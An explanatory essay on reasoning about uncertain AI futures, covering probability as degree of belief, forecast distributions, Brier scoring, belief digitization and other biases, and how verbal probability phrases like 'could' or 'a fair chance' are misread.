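# Reasoning about uncertain AI futures: why "maybe" is hard, and which methods help

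## What does it mean to say that something may happen?

People often hear claims such as "AI may replace most office work by 2035" from company founders, ministers and relatives. Forecasting turns such possibilities into estimates that people can later check, and it draws on statistics, psychology and the philosophy of probability. A forecaster would want to know more before agreeing or disagreeing with the claim about office work.

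The claim "AI may replace most office work by 2035" is unclear in three ways. First, it doesn't specify what would count. "Office work" could mean whole jobs or the tasks within them, "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and "replace" could mean that AI can do the work or that employers have handed it over. Second, "by 2035" could mean before that year begins or before it ends, and it covers both 2028 and 2034, a difference that would matter a lot to a student choosing a degree. Third, the claim doesn't specify how likely this is, since "may" fits both a 5% chance and an 80% chance.

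The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, finds the same gaps in newspaper columns. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2015), he complains that pundits make dramatic claims with "could" and "might" but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can work out how often they are right. Official reports can have these gaps too. One key finding in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is that "AI could cause significant labour displacement by 2030". Taken by itself, that sentence has a date, but no threshold for "significant" and no probability.

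### Probability as degree of belief

A number would specify how likely an event is, but philosophers have long disagreed about what such a number measures. On one view, it measures a frequency, so the probability of heads is the share of tosses that land heads, and the probability that a 40-year-old man dies this year is the share of 40-year-old men who do. This works for coins and life insurance, but not for events that happen only once. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, for which the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair or biased the coin is. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist of the last century, accepted this consequence and held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning. By that standard, nobody could give a probability that AI will replace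 office work by 2035, because that is a one-time event.

Frequencies also depend on which group one counts. Hájek gives the example of his own chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he counts himself among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. One cannot tell from the frequencies alone which group is the right one.

Forecasters of one-off events rely on the other view, that a probability is a degree of belief (philosophers also say "credence"). It is a number from 0 to 100% for how strongly someone expects an event, given what that person knows. The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). He asks people for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will come up heads, and they say 50–50. Then he flips it, peeks, covers it and asks for *their* probability now. Most people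 hesitate, then reluctantly repeat 50–50. The coin has landed and no randomness is left, so the number can only describe their ignorance. Spiegelhalter has seen the coin, so he would give a different number, and neither he nor they would be making a mistake.

A probability can apply to an event that happens only once. In early 2011, President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Although bin Laden was either there or not, their estimates ran from about 35% to 95%, with a middle value of about 75%. Obama remarked that it sounded like a coin flip. Tetlock suspects that Obama would have said three to one if friends had offered the same range of odds on a basketball team, and that people treat numbers as off limits for serious one-off questions, though they use them readily in sport. The political scientist Robert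 Axelrod, who heard Tetlock tell the story, read the remark more kindly. He thought "50–50" probably meant that the matter was unsettled and that the president would have to take responsibility for the choice.

A betting price gives the degree of belief a more exact meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI has replaced most office work by the end of 2035, and nothing otherwise. Someone who would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30 cents gives that outcome a probability of 30%. Betting prices also show why degrees of belief must obey the ordinary rules of probability. A person who pays 60 cents for that ticket and another 60 cents for the opposite ticket will lose 20 cents whatever happens, because exactly one of the tickets will pay $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a person avoids it only if the two probabilities add up to 100%.

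The betting test reveals little about a person's beliefs if they could never spend the winnings. Hájek recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. One repair is to ask what price he would regard as fair, whether or not he bets. The same difficulty applies to P(doom), the informal name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, and is one reason people argue over it.

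Spiegelhalter thinks that outside quantum physics and a few special cases, such as dice and lotteries, there is no true probability to discover. No instrument measures the chance of rain the way a thermometer measures temperature. He takes the slogan "probability does not exist" from the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, replies that de Finetti was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world, not that it is real as a judgement. On either reading, probability is not just a matter of taste. Some judgements are plainly worse than others, and outcomes can show this, as they would for anyone who is 99.9% sure of being able to fly off a roof.

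### What a probability depends on

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. For example, someone might give a 30% chance that most office work will be replaced by 2035, but a 60% chance if AI systems can run a project unsupervised by 2030. A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. In the bin Laden case, Tetlock points to the many earlier American operations against suspected terrorists in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which offered at least a rough base rate.

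People often make mistakes when they have to use both together. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave their subjects a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. The base rate of cancer among the women is 1%. If a woman has cancer, the chance of a positive mammogram is 80%; if she does not, it is 9.6%. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, while about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive. The chance of cancer given a positive test is therefore 80 out of 1,030, or roughly 8%. Anyone who answers "80%" has mixed up two conditional probabilities and ignored the base rate. Decades of studies have found doctors, nurses and even statisticians neglecting base rates.

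### A spread of dates

A "by when" question needs more than one number for an answer. Someone who thinks seriously about when AI will replace most office work will give some probability to many different years, and these probabilities together form a distribution. Here is an invented example, which skips most years to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
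|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 30% | 40% |
| 2032 | 20% | 60% |
| 2035 | 10% | 70% |
| 2040 | 10% | 80% |
| 2050 | 10% | 90% |
| 2072 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2030. The median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2032. The mean, the average of all the years weighted by their chances, is 2038. All three are correct summaries of the same opinion. They differ by up to eight years because the event cannot happen much earlier than 2029 but could happen much later, which skews the distribution to the right and raises the mean. Moving the last 10% from 2072 to 2172 would raise the mean to 2048 without changing the mode or the median. If that 10% stood for "never", there would be no mean, which is a good reason to prefer the median for events that might not occur.

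The mode can also mislead readers. In the table, 2030 is the most likely year, but the chance that the event has happened by the end of 2030 is only 40%. Someone who hears "most likely in 2030" and expects the event by then has misunderstood the forecaster.

Real forecasts have this shape. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is the lead author of AI 2027, a detailed story of very fast AI progress. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. These figures date from early 2026; the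 group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly earlier dates. Ord's own distribution, for a somewhat different milestone, is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

A distribution also addresses the opening sentence more fully than "may" does. Once the forecaster has defined what would count, the table gives a 70% chance by the end of 2035 and a different chance for any other deadline.

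### Checking the numbers

If someone gives a 70% chance that AI will replace most office work by the end of 2035 and it doesn't, that outcome alone can't show whether the forecast was wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Many forecasts together can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. This test relies on frequency, but it is measured across the forecaster's repeated judgements, so it can include events that each happen only once, such as an election, a rocket launch and a court ruling.

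People can become well calibrated, but it is hard. Mellers and colleagues cite weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, all well calibrated in their own fields. These people get quick, clear feedback and many chances to learn from it, while someone predicting what office work will be like in 2035 gets neither.

The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

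The squaring matters. Imagine a forecaster who privately believes 70% and wonders whether to announce something bolder or safer.

| Announced forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score to expect, believing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If someone believes *p* and announces *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The choice of *f* doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *f* equals *p*. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) explains that this incentive for honesty disappears without the squaring, because a forecaster graded on the plain gap between forecast and outcome would do best by always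 announcing 0 or 100%.

Good calibration by itself can be almost useless. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) lists ten real forecasts for ten occasions, on three of which it rained. Someone who had said "30% chance of rain" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. On the modern scale (Brier's own runs from 0 to 2, so his figures are halved here), always saying 30% scores 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The actual forecaster, who gave high chances on some occasions and low ones on others, scored about 0.095. Brier concluded that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%, provided that the forecaster can justify them. He attributed some of the criticism of his score to forecasters' disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain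 with much confidence.

Kučinskas and colleagues report a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 on a large set of questions for superforecasters, people with top records in scored tournaments. A forecaster who gave 71% to everything that happened and 29% to everything that did not would get the same score. Raw scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are much easier than others.

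### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives a probability, or a probability distribution, for an outcome that people will later know. A scenario is a connected description of one way the future could go, and it may have no probability attached. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and few workers outside certain sectors lose their jobs. In "Transformation Economy", progress continues, humans are no longer involved in most tasks, and most of the profits go overseas. Officials are meant to test a policy against each scenario to see where it fails.

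The office states that the scenarios are not predictions and that their likelihood is outside the scope of its work. Nobody could simply divide 100% probability among the five, because they overlap. The real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does not intervene, so none should be expected to happen exactly as written. An official can learn from "Transformation Economy" how mass displacement might affect tax revenue, but not whether to expect that displacement.

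People often mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast, or something merely possible for something likely. The following sections discuss why they do this, what information is lost when a probability is expressed as a word, a date or a story, and which methods can turn a "maybe" into a useful probability. Later sections cover how well those methods have worked for AI, whether a probability of catastrophe is meaningful, and how people can act together when they disagree about the odds.

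## Why do people reduce several possible futures to one?

The psychologist Amos Tversky joked that most people have only three settings for probability: "gonna happen", "not gonna happen" and "maybe". Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner retell the joke in *Superforecasting* (2015) and guess that three settings were enough for early humans. Someone who heard a rustle in long grass could run, relax or stay alert, and knowing the chance of a lion more exactly would not have added a fourth option. Nobody can test this guess directly, but psychologists have tested how people handle probabilities now. Most people can give a sensible number when asked, but they tend to lose track of it when they have to use it.

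### Treating the likeliest possibility as certain

Imagine a woman who gives a 70% chance that AI keeps improving at its present pace until 2035. If it does, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will replace most office work by then. If progress slows, she thinks the chance is only 10%. To get her overall probability, she should weight each branch by its own chance:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%.

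But she may well think "progress will probably continue" and then reason as if it certainly will, which gives 80%. This leaves out the 30% chance of a slowdown. The psychologist Samuel Johnson and his co-authors call this belief digitization, because the person treats a probability as a 1 or a 0.

Considering only the likelier branch does the most damage when the branches are about equally likely. Suppose two colleagues agree that an outcome has an 80% chance if progress continues and a 10% chance if it doesn't, but one gives continued progress a 55% chance and the other gives it 45%. They should nearly agree on the outcome's overall chance, at 48.5% and 41.5%. If each considers only the likelier branch, one will say 80% and the other 10%.

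In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) tested for this error with stories about a lake. Participants read that juga snails cause a lake to lose both its sculpin fish and its crayfish, while scuta snails cause it to lose only the sculpin and aspera snails only the crayfish. Crescent Lake had lost both. Juga snails could explain that, and so could scuta and aspera snails together, but most people thought the single cause was more likely. Participants then estimated the chance that the lake also had a bacteria outbreak. The researchers varied whether each explanation led to an outbreak "occasionally" or "usually".

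| What participants did or knew | Outbreak occasional under both explanations | Usual under the likelier one only | Usual under the less likely one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| They picked the better explanation | 51% | 72% | 49% |
| They gave each explanation a probability (on average 66% and 34%) | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| The researchers told them the probabilities (about 65% and 35%) | 66% | 71% | 61% |
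| The researchers also told them that "occasionally" meant 20% and "usually" 80% | 34% | 65% | 48% |

Anyone who weighs both explanations should give a higher estimate in the last column than in the first. People did not do this in the top three rows, even when they themselves had just given the less likely explanation a one-in-three chance. They did in the bottom row, where they had every number they needed, but their estimates differed by only 14 points instead of the correct 21 (20% versus 41%). Johnson and his co-authors suggest that a full set of numbers lets people treat the question as a maths problem instead of relying on intuition.

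Other psychologists had found the effect two decades earlier, in studies of how people classify things. In *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross showed people coloured shapes that several children had supposedly drawn, and asked them to guess the colour of a new square. One child had probably drawn the square, but another might have. Anyone who considered both children's drawings would choose a different colour from someone who considered only the likelier child's. After allowing for slips and lucky guesses, the researchers estimated that only about a quarter of answers took both children's drawings into account.

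The researchers' attempts to correct this error matter for anyone who publishes forecasts. When participants wrote down a percentage for every child, the share of answers that used both children rose from 34% to 69%. When the researchers supplied the percentages instead, the share was no higher than in the ordinary version (32%, compared with 47%). That comparison had only 15 people in each group, although a pilot with 30 more people also showed no gain. Even when two children were equally likely to have drawn the shape, just over half the answers relied on one of them. 14 of 16 participants favoured the child whose drawings were higher on the page.

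Training can help, but perhaps only within a person's own field. Hayes and Chen (2008), in *Clinical expertise and reasoning with uncertain categories*, gave uncertain cases to expert clinical psychologists, clinical graduates and students of other subjects. Both clinical groups took the less likely diagnosis into account, but the other students ignored it. When the cases were not clinical, all three groups ignored the less likely option.

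*Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (Johnson and Hill, 2017) reports experiments in which people's forecasts barely reflected the less likely of two policies. Some participants read that a foreign government had a 70% chance of raising public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it, and then predicted the level of a stock index in three months. They expected a rise of 0.33% when neither policy was likely to lift the market. When the 30% policy was likely to lift it, they expected 0.37%, although weighing both policies would have given about 1.75%. Participants may have been reporting the mode instead of the mean, in which case their answers would be reasonable, but Johnson and Hill reply that this explanation works only if nearly everyone read the question that way. Investing experience made no difference in the experiments, though the participants were recruited online and few of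 them were probably professional traders.

People do notice an unlikely possibility if it frightens them. In Zhu and Murphy's *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (2013), students read about Brian, whose doctor thinks his sore throat is a minor infection but mentions a small chance of a cold (in one version) or throat cancer (in another). Across ten such stories, mentioning a dangerous alternative raised students' estimates of the bad outcome that matched it (surgery, in Brian's case) by about 10 points, while mentioning a harmless alternative made no reliable difference to estimates of its own matching outcome. In a second experiment, the danger was the most likely explanation, but some students denied this.

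People also seem to do better at choosing an action than at predicting. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, asked which of two books a professor should bring to a student who was 65% likely to study science and 35% likely to study business. One book had a 54% chance of being useful and the other 43%, but the first looked better only to someone who counted both subjects. With the figures shown on screen, people chose correctly in such problems 56% of the time, and about 70% of the time in a follow-up with three options. But when one possibility was at least 90% likely and they should have followed it, they still hedged in a quarter to a third of cases. Some may just have been averaging the figures.

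Psychologists disagree about the cause. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, report the same pattern across eight studies. They attribute it to the effort of imagination, arguing that people predict what follows from a hypothesis by simulating a world in which it is true, and struggle to simulate several such worlds. But *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty* describes many people treating probabilities as yes-or-no facts in a puzzle about a taxi and a witness. The puzzle gave them the chances directly, so overload from a long chain of reasoning can't explain the result. Another view is that beliefs were never probabilities. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) defends a version of this, on the grounds that people revise and retract beliefs in a way they do not revise probabilities. If that is right, participants who settled on juga snails had formed a belief rather than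 rounded 66% up to 100%, though their predictions would still lose money in a bet.

### Paying to wait

Sometimes people don't think through either possible outcome. For *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would end the next day, but they could pay a non-refundable $5 to extend it by a day. Some students imagined that they had passed, and others that they had failed. The rest imagined that they would learn their result after the offer ended, so they would have to pay the $5 to know it before choosing.

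| | Buy | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result unknown | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew the result would buy the holiday, whatever the result was. Most of those who did not know it would pay to find out first. This appears to break the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event happens should make that choice without knowing. Tversky and Shafir thought that people in doubt are reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. In support, they found that people follow the principle once they know what they would prefer under each outcome.

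These group percentages don't rule out that some students wanted the holiday only if they passed and others only if they failed, in which case all of them would have had a good reason to wait. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, mostly addressed this possibility by asking a further group to decide for both results. Only about a third of that group chose differently depending on the result, far fewer than the 61% who paid to wait. Shafir and his co-authors suggest that people wait because they want a reason for what they choose, rather than out of mental laziness. A student who passed can take the holiday as a reward, and one who failed can take it as a consolation, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason.

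The holiday result has replicated better than a companion experiment about gambling, in which people imagined having played a coin-flip bet that won them $200 or lost them $100, and decided whether to play again. Of the original participants, 69% would play again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% would if they did not yet know the outcome. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both problems with 890 people. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. It was 0.30 for the holiday problem (0.22 in the original) and 0.11 for the gamble (0.26 in the original). FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication result as mixed.

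Some evidence suggests that professionals behave similarly. Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla reported in *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information* (2001) that nurses were more willing to give a kidney to a relative if they first had to wait for a test of their suitability than if they knew from the start that they were suitable.

### How children come to see two possibilities

Young children also prepare for one outcome when two are possible. In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it could fall out of either of two openings. Most two-year-olds put a hand under only one opening, as did the chimpanzees and orangutans in the study. Most four-year-olds covered both from the first trial. Redshaw, Suddendorf and others later found that young children in three cultures prepared for both openings.

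Brian Leahy and Susan Carey propose in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020) that a young child imagines one possible outcome and takes it as fact, not as one option among several. In the experiments they cite, an adult hides one sticker under a single cup and another under one of a pair of cups, then lets the child look under one cup. The single cup is certain to have a sticker, while each cup in the pair has a 50% chance. A child who imagines the sticker under one cup of the pair, and believes it, will think two cups are certain to have a sticker and should pick the single cup only half the time. Three-year-olds pick it only a little more often than that.

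Critics reply that a child may understand that both openings are possible and still be unable to plan two actions at once. Three-year-olds have done better in some less demanding tasks, and so have chimpanzees. Engelmann and colleagues reported in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023) that chimpanzees more often guarded two pieces of food when a human competitor might try to take either than when they knew which one was at risk.

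Adults pass the tube test easily, so lacking the idea of two possibilities isn't why they reduce several futures to one. Leahy and Carey's account of toddlers resembles what Johnson found in adults, but nobody has shown that the adult habit develops from the toddlers' one.

### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

When researchers ask people how likely something is, from 0 to 100%, far more answer 50% than 40% or 60%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many of these people mean "I have no idea" rather than a probability of 50%. In line with this, fewer people answer 50% when they can mark a point on a printed scale instead of producing a figure themselves, and people who are less comfortable with numbers give the answer more often.

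The habit of answering "fifty-fifty" can badly distort an average. In a large American survey in the 1990s, teenagers put their chance of dying within a year at close to 20% on average, when the true rate was below 0.1%. A cluster of 50% answers helped raise that average. Such answers can also add up to more than 100%. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" to each of four mutually exclusive AI futures has assigned them a total probability of 200%.

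Some people who say 50% mean that the two outcomes are equally likely, and others are just unsure. The US Health and Retirement Study has asked a follow-up question to tell these groups apart, and many people said they were unsure. Forecasters can also say 50% when they are unsure. Tetlock and Gardner report that the people in their tournaments who used 50% most often were less accurate than the rest.

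### Small chances, certainty and unknown odds

Even people who know the exact odds do not treat every percentage point alike. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. They asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain money. Then they divided both chances by four. With a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize. People also give too much weight to tiny chances. Given a choice between 5 pounds for sure and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 pounds, 72% preferred the long shot. When the same sums were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain, much as people do when they buy insurance.

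In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to such choices. For gains, a typical person gives a probability *p* the weight *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is about 0.61.

| Stated chance | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the decision | 5.5% | 19% | 42% | 71% | 91% | 100% |

The step from 99% to 100% adds about nine points to the weight people give an outcome, about the same as a large part of the rise from 50% to 70%. These weights describe choices, not beliefs, so a person can know that a chance is 1% and still act as if it were larger.

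*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an effect close to belief digitization. Participants had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, and had to decide beforehand whether they would then take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. About three-quarters chose the $30. Only 42% chose it in a one-stage version with the same overall odds, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. People who chose the $30 in the two-stage game had a 75% chance of getting nothing, but they treated the $30 as if it were certain. Tversky and Kahneman also report that university staff and doctors reverse their choices when the wording of a problem changes.

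In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 problems with about 4,000 people in 19 countries. Most of the results held, though often in weaker form. The explanation for them is less certain. In *Cognitive uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber note that people also squeeze probabilities towards the middle when they update beliefs or answer surveys about inflation, where no prize is involved. They think people who are unsure of the right answer tend towards a middling one, and they find more squeezing among people who say they are unsure. People who learn the odds by trying a gamble repeatedly, instead of reading a description, often give rare events too little weight rather than too much, partly because they may never have seen one. Nobody can learn the odds of a first AI catastrophe through repeated experience, so people have only descriptions to go on.

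Forecasts about AI seldom come with odds as firm as a gamble's. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between known and unknown odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather draw from the known urn, whether red or black wins. No estimate of the unknown mix can justify both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

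Many experiments since have found this dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, though people often prefer the unknown urn when the chance of winning is small. Experts show the aversion too. Hogarth and Kunreuther found in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989) that professional actuaries set higher premiums when the probability of a loss was vague. Craig Fox and Tversky argued in 1995 that the aversion comes from comparing known odds with unknown ones. People who saw both urns would pay about $24 for a chance to win $100 from the known urn and about $15 for the same chance from the unknown one. Separate groups who each saw only one urn would pay about $18, whichever urn they saw. Later studies found that separating the urns shrinks the gap but does not always eliminate it.

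### Is one working story good enough?

Johnson and Hill partly defend belief digitization. Everyday reasoning can take many steps, and people cannot keep track of every possibility. A chain of five yes-or-no questions has 32 paths. If someone can follow only one path, the most likely one is the best choice.

The likeliest path may still be a poor guide. If it has five steps, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, the whole path has only a 17% chance. People often judge such a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Following the likeliest path is sensible when mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, as when someone guesses the way to a station. But a government that builds its pension system around a single story about AI may not discover for twenty years that the story was wrong.

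People cannot simply replace stories with tables of numbers. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, Clayton (2026) argues that modelled climate futures often fail to guide action, partly because they influence decisions more when decision-makers can imagine them. Stories can sharpen judgement or mislead it, so she wants institutions to combine them with calculation and keep the uncertainty explicit.

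### How people may hear a spread of AI outcomes

None of the experiments above used AI forecasts, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, peaks in 2028 but stretches past 2050. A listener who digitizes will probably keep 2028 and drop the rest, then choose a degree or a mortgage as if the date were settled. Another listener, who finds slow progress slightly more likely, may plan as if nothing will change. The two could argue without noticing that their probabilities are close.

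Research findings conflict on how people will respond to a 5% chance of catastrophe. Belief digitization suggests that they will ignore it, while prospect theory suggests that they will give it more than 5% of the weight. Zhu and Murphy's stories suggest that their response depends on how frightening the catastrophe sounds. If so, a vivid speaker and a dry one could get opposite reactions to the same number. If a speaker says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, some of the audience will probably deny it outright.

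Like the students who paid to wait for their exam results, officials may wait for better forecasts even when they would fund the same measure, such as stronger computer security for hospitals, whether AI progress is fast or slow. Open disagreement among forecasters could make officials more eager to wait, since people dislike unknown odds.

Publishing the probability of each scenario may not help much by itself. In both the lake and the drawing experiments, people who received those figures still ignored the less likely option. In the lake experiments, they did better once they also learned how likely the outcome was under each possibility. A forecaster who says "70% fast progress, 30% slow" should therefore probably add the chance of mass job losses in each case. Asking readers to write down their own percentages first might also help, but doing so helped people in the drawing experiments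 and not in the lake experiments.

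## What is lost when chances are put in words?

Someone can have sensible odds for several AI futures and still fail to convey them, because most people describe chances in words. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department planner asked Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This alarmed the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

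Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), his essay on the episode, Kent recalls that this spread troubled him perhaps more than the planner's misreading. The board had issued 28 estimates before this one, and its members may have spent months agreeing on phrases while meaning different odds by them.

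### Kent's scale

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to solve the problem by assigning odds to words. They began with eleven phrases but settled on five because they decided that neither the evidence nor the readers could support finer distinctions.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
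| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The scale has gaps (no phrase covers 15%, for example), and Kent did not quite keep to it. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", but elsewhere says it means about 25%.

"Possible" has no number on the scale. Kent reserved it, along with "could", "may" and "might", for important events whose chances analysts could not estimate. He points out that in a ten-horse race it is possible for any horse to win, even the one with three legs. He also banned phrases such as "serious possibility", because the adjective implies odds without specifying them.

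Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at his scale. Others, whom he called the "poets", accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also argued, and Kent admitted, that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. According to a later introduction to his essay, his efforts to put numbers on such judgements did not prevail. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* reports that a researcher named Barclay asked NATO officers to turn phrases about probability into numbers, and concluded that they were not following Kent's scale "even though they were familiar with it".

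### "A fair chance"

In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told the president in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the landing at the Bay of Pigs, which failed, and Gray later blamed his own wording. Nobody can know whether "30%" would have changed Kennedy's mind, but he would have known what his advisers thought.

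About sixty years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what probability they took "a fair chance" to mean. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and the median was 60%, twice what the chiefs had meant.

### What readers take the words to mean

Other phrases vary as much. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people for *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), and most answers for "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski has since run a larger online quiz, which he describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Thimons (2026) tabulates the answers of 5,174 people in *Tidy Tuesday*.

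| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Could happen, might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

The participants were volunteers, mostly well-educated people in Britain and America, so the general public may answer differently. The participants disagreed most about "realistic possibility", although Kucharski notes that it officially means 40–50% in Britain.

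The UK Government Office for Science found that "AI could cause significant labour displacement by 2030". If officials read "could" as the quiz-takers did, most will put the chance between 15% and 60%, and about one in five will put it outside that range. Kent would have taken "could" to mean that nobody had estimated the chance. That may be what the office intended, since it declined to say how likely its scenarios were. Kent also noticed that "could" sometimes describes an ability, as in "the Soviets could develop such a radar". In that sense, the finding means only that AI will be able to displace many workers by 2030, whether or not employers use it to do so.

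"Likely" causes a different problem when the forecast is a date or an amount. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a “likely” amount?*, found that people call the most typical value "likely" even when its probability is low. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts peaks in 2028, so a journalist might write that he thinks it is "likely in 2028", although he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then.

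How people interpret a probability word also depends on the subject. Drug leaflets in the European Union call a side effect "rare" if it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. In the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021), people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. Having language models read reports for people may not remove the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models turned probability words into numbers much as people do, but the models' prior beliefs about a statement distorted the numbers more than people's prior beliefs did.

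### Defining the words

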